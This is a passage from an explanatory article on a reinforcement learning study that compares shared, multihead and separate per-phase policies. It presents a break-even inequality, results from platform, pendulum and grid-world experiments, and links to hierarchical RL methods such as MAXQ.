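$$\pi(a \mid s, m) = \pi_m(a \mid s)$$

We can split any shared policy into separate ones by reading the equation from right to left. The two designs therefore have the same best possible return when function size is unlimited, so any difference between trained agents must come from finite networks, limited data or the training procedure.

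To predict the difference, Loussouarn and colleagues divide each phase into two parts. In the opening part, rewards still depend heavily on the state inherited from the previous phase. Later, the agent has settled and this influence is small. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the phase taken up by the opening part. The settled gain $G$ is how much more reward per step separate policies earn after settling, and the handoff cost $K$ is how much less they earn before it. Separate policies do better in that phase when

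$$(1-\lambda)\,G > \lambda K$$

If $G$ and $K$ are both 10 and settling takes 100 steps, separation loses 10 per step in a phase of 100 steps, breaks even at 200 steps and gains 6 per step at 500. The inequality can predict whether separation will help if one can estimate $G$ and $K$ beforehand, for instance from short pilot runs. If one measures them on fully trained agents, it only summarizes a result that is already known.

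They trained PPO agents in three environments:

- **Communication platforms.** Two platforms about 19 kilometres up move over a square region 300 kilometres wide to serve as many users as possible. Each phase has its own two cells with high demand.
- **Pendulum.** A motor has to hold a pendulum at a target angle that changes from phase to phase.
- **Grid world.** An agent moves on a 9-by-9 grid whose goal and walls can change with the phase.

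Besides the shared and separate policies, they tested a "multihead" policy, which shares its lower layers but has separate output weights for each phase.

A platform needs at most 100 steps to cross the region. Loussouarn and colleagues assumed that $G$ and $K$ are about equal and predicted that the two designs would break even at phases of about 200 steps. With 20 phases of 100 steps, the shared policy earned 31.75 per step and the separate policies 20.88. At 200 steps, the separate policies earned 31.90 and the multihead policy 32.26, both slightly more than the shared policy. At 500 steps, the separate policies earned 42.36 and the multihead policy 34.15. The prediction was good, although its assumption about $G$ and $K$ was a rough guess.

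More training did not remove the lead. With 20 phases of 500 steps, the average rewards per step over three runs were:

| Total steps of training | Shared | Multihead | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 26.16 | 33.52 | 43.33 |
| 10 million | 31.16 | 35.41 | 46.39 |
| 20 million | 30.10 | 37.37 | 46.72 |

### Why the separate policies did better

The shared network's size alone seems unlikely to explain why it did worse than separate policies. With two hidden layers of 256 units each, it earned 27.06, compared with 42.34 for separate policies. Doubling the width of those layers reduced this to 24.27. Four layers gave 29.51, six gave 29.04 and eight gave 23.30. However, the test was not equal, because even the eight-layer network had only about a third as many weights as the twenty separate policies combined.

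Interference was another candidate. Let $g_m$ be the gradient that would improve phase $m$. Loussouarn and colleagues measured

$$A = \frac{\left\|\sum_m g_m\right\|^2}{\sum_m \|g_m\|^2}$$

which is 1 if the gradients are all at right angles, and less than 1 if they mostly oppose one another. For the shared policy, $A$ stayed between 0.95 and 1.05 with 2, 5, 10 or 20 phases. Between 46% and 60% of pairs of gradients pointed in opposing directions, but the helpful and harmful effects nearly cancelled, and the combined update was harmful to at most 2% of phases. Gradient surgery raised the reward only from 25.54 to 28.87, and a related method reached 28.05.

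These measurements are good evidence against strong conflict between phases at the moments they cover. Like other measures based on loss gradients, they can miss interference with already correct behaviour.

Loussouarn and colleagues instead blame "gradient dilution". As the number of phases rose from 2 to 20, the cosine between one phase's gradient and the combined update fell from 0.675 to 0.195, so each update did less for any one phase. If the gradients were orthogonal and equal in length, the cosine would be $1/\sqrt{M}$ for $M$ phases, or 0.71 for 2 phases and 0.22 for 20.

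But dilution alone doesn't explain the gap. With 20 phases, each update to the shared policy makes about a twentieth as much progress on a given phase as an update devoted to that phase would. The shared policy also learns from all the experience, so it gets 20 times as many updates as each separate policy. For small steps of plain gradient descent, the two effects cancel.

The training conditions may matter more. The shared policy trained on complete runs, so it started each later phase with the platforms where the previous one had left them. Each separate policy trained on a single phase, with the platforms in random positions and no users left over. The shared and separate policies therefore differed in their training experience as well as their weights.

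In one variant, the separate policies started practice from states collected in complete runs, and their reward with 20 million training steps fell from 46.35 to 36.69. The drop removed more than half of their lead over the shared policy and left them about level with the multihead policy. Loussouarn and colleagues interpret it as a sign that simple handoff training disrupts learning within each phase. It could equally mean that fresh starts gave the separate policies better practice. Training a shared policy on the same fresh, single-phase episodes would help decide between these explanations, but the researchers trained their shared policies only on complete runs.

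Some evidence suggests that the combined behaviour is hard to fit into one network. Loussouarn and colleagues trained a shared policy to imitate the separate policies, so it did not have to discover good behaviour through rewards. It scored only 12.95, and a larger network with more training reached 27.73. A shared policy could in principle copy the separate ones exactly, but this training did not find one that did.

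### What sharing gains

A shared policy can learn from every phase's data. The pendulum experiments show how much this is worth, because Loussouarn and colleagues could vary the distance between targets and leave everything else alone. They used ten phases and five million training steps in total, so each separate policy got 500,000. Rewards are negative, and values closer to zero are better:

| Spread of the targets | Shared | Multihead | Separate |
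|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all the same) | −1.37 | −2.79 | −6.01 |
| 0.25 | −2.19 | −2.59 | −5.11 |
| 0.5 | −3.98 | −3.84 | −3.98 |
| 0.75 | −2.67 | −2.69 | −2.61 |
| 1 (widest) | −1.69 | −1.64 | −1.60 |

Changing the spread also changes how hard the targets are to hold, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. When all ten phases had the same target, separate policies had to learn one skill ten times, and they lost to sharing by 4.64. They caught up when each policy had two million steps. At the widest spread, separate policies won by only 0.09. An agent that doesn't know how similar its phases are therefore risks more here by separating them than by sharing, at least with this much data.

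Carry-over between decisions that share weights is helpful here. One could try to keep this benefit by training a shared policy first, then giving each phase its own copy to refine. In the grid world, this often helped when data were scarce. For the platforms, it cut the reward from 46.37 to 13.44 with 20 phases of 500 steps.

Training on complete runs also lets an agent learn that a choice in one phase affects the next. Loussouarn and colleagues tested this in a two-phase grid world. In the first phase, the agent can take a goal worth 1 or a safe goal worth less. If it takes the larger reward, it starts the second phase behind a wall and cannot reach the next goal. When the safe goal was worth 0.9, the shared policy chose it in 96% of episodes and the multihead policy in 98%. Separate policies chose it in 10%, because the first-phase policy had trained on that phase alone and never experienced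 the wall.

In a related experiment, they took trained agents and changed only where each phase began. Either the agent stayed where the previous phase had left it, or the program moved it to a random place from which it could reach the goal. The table gives the separate policies' reward per step minus the shared policy's:

| Layout in the second phase | Position carried over | Position reset |
|---|---|---|
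| Same goal, no wall | −0.041 | +0.004 |
| New goal, wall with a gap | +0.068 | +0.073 |
| New goal, closed wall | −0.080 | +0.006 |

The policies were the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the handoff. With a closed wall, the agent could never recover from a bad starting position, and the separate policies lost. A gap in the wall made recovery possible, and the separate policies won even without a reset.

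Researchers who divide tasks into subroutines have long known about this problem. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* describes a method that learns much faster than ordinary Q-learning but is designed to find a "recursively optimal" policy, in which each subroutine is best for its own subtask and may not suit the whole task. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, explain that an agent may act badly if it ignores the value of the state in which a subroutine ends. But that value depends on all the rewards that follow, so representing it can require information about much of the task. They show that the agent can often avoid this requirement by building the value from Q-functions it already has for higher-level decisions.

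An agent can pass value between phases even if its sub-policies have separate weights. At the end of each phase, the program could reward the sub-policy with the discounted value that the next sub-policy assigns to its starting state, as the winner of an auction in the cloned Vickrey society receives the next highest bid. In the grid world with the wall, this reward would be larger after the safe goal, so the sub-policy for the first phase could learn to choose that goal. Its corrections would then depend on the next sub-policy's estimates, which is the one-way dependence that the relevance graph requires. If someone later opened a gap in the wall, the first sub-policy would have to learn again, although nothing in its own phase had changed.
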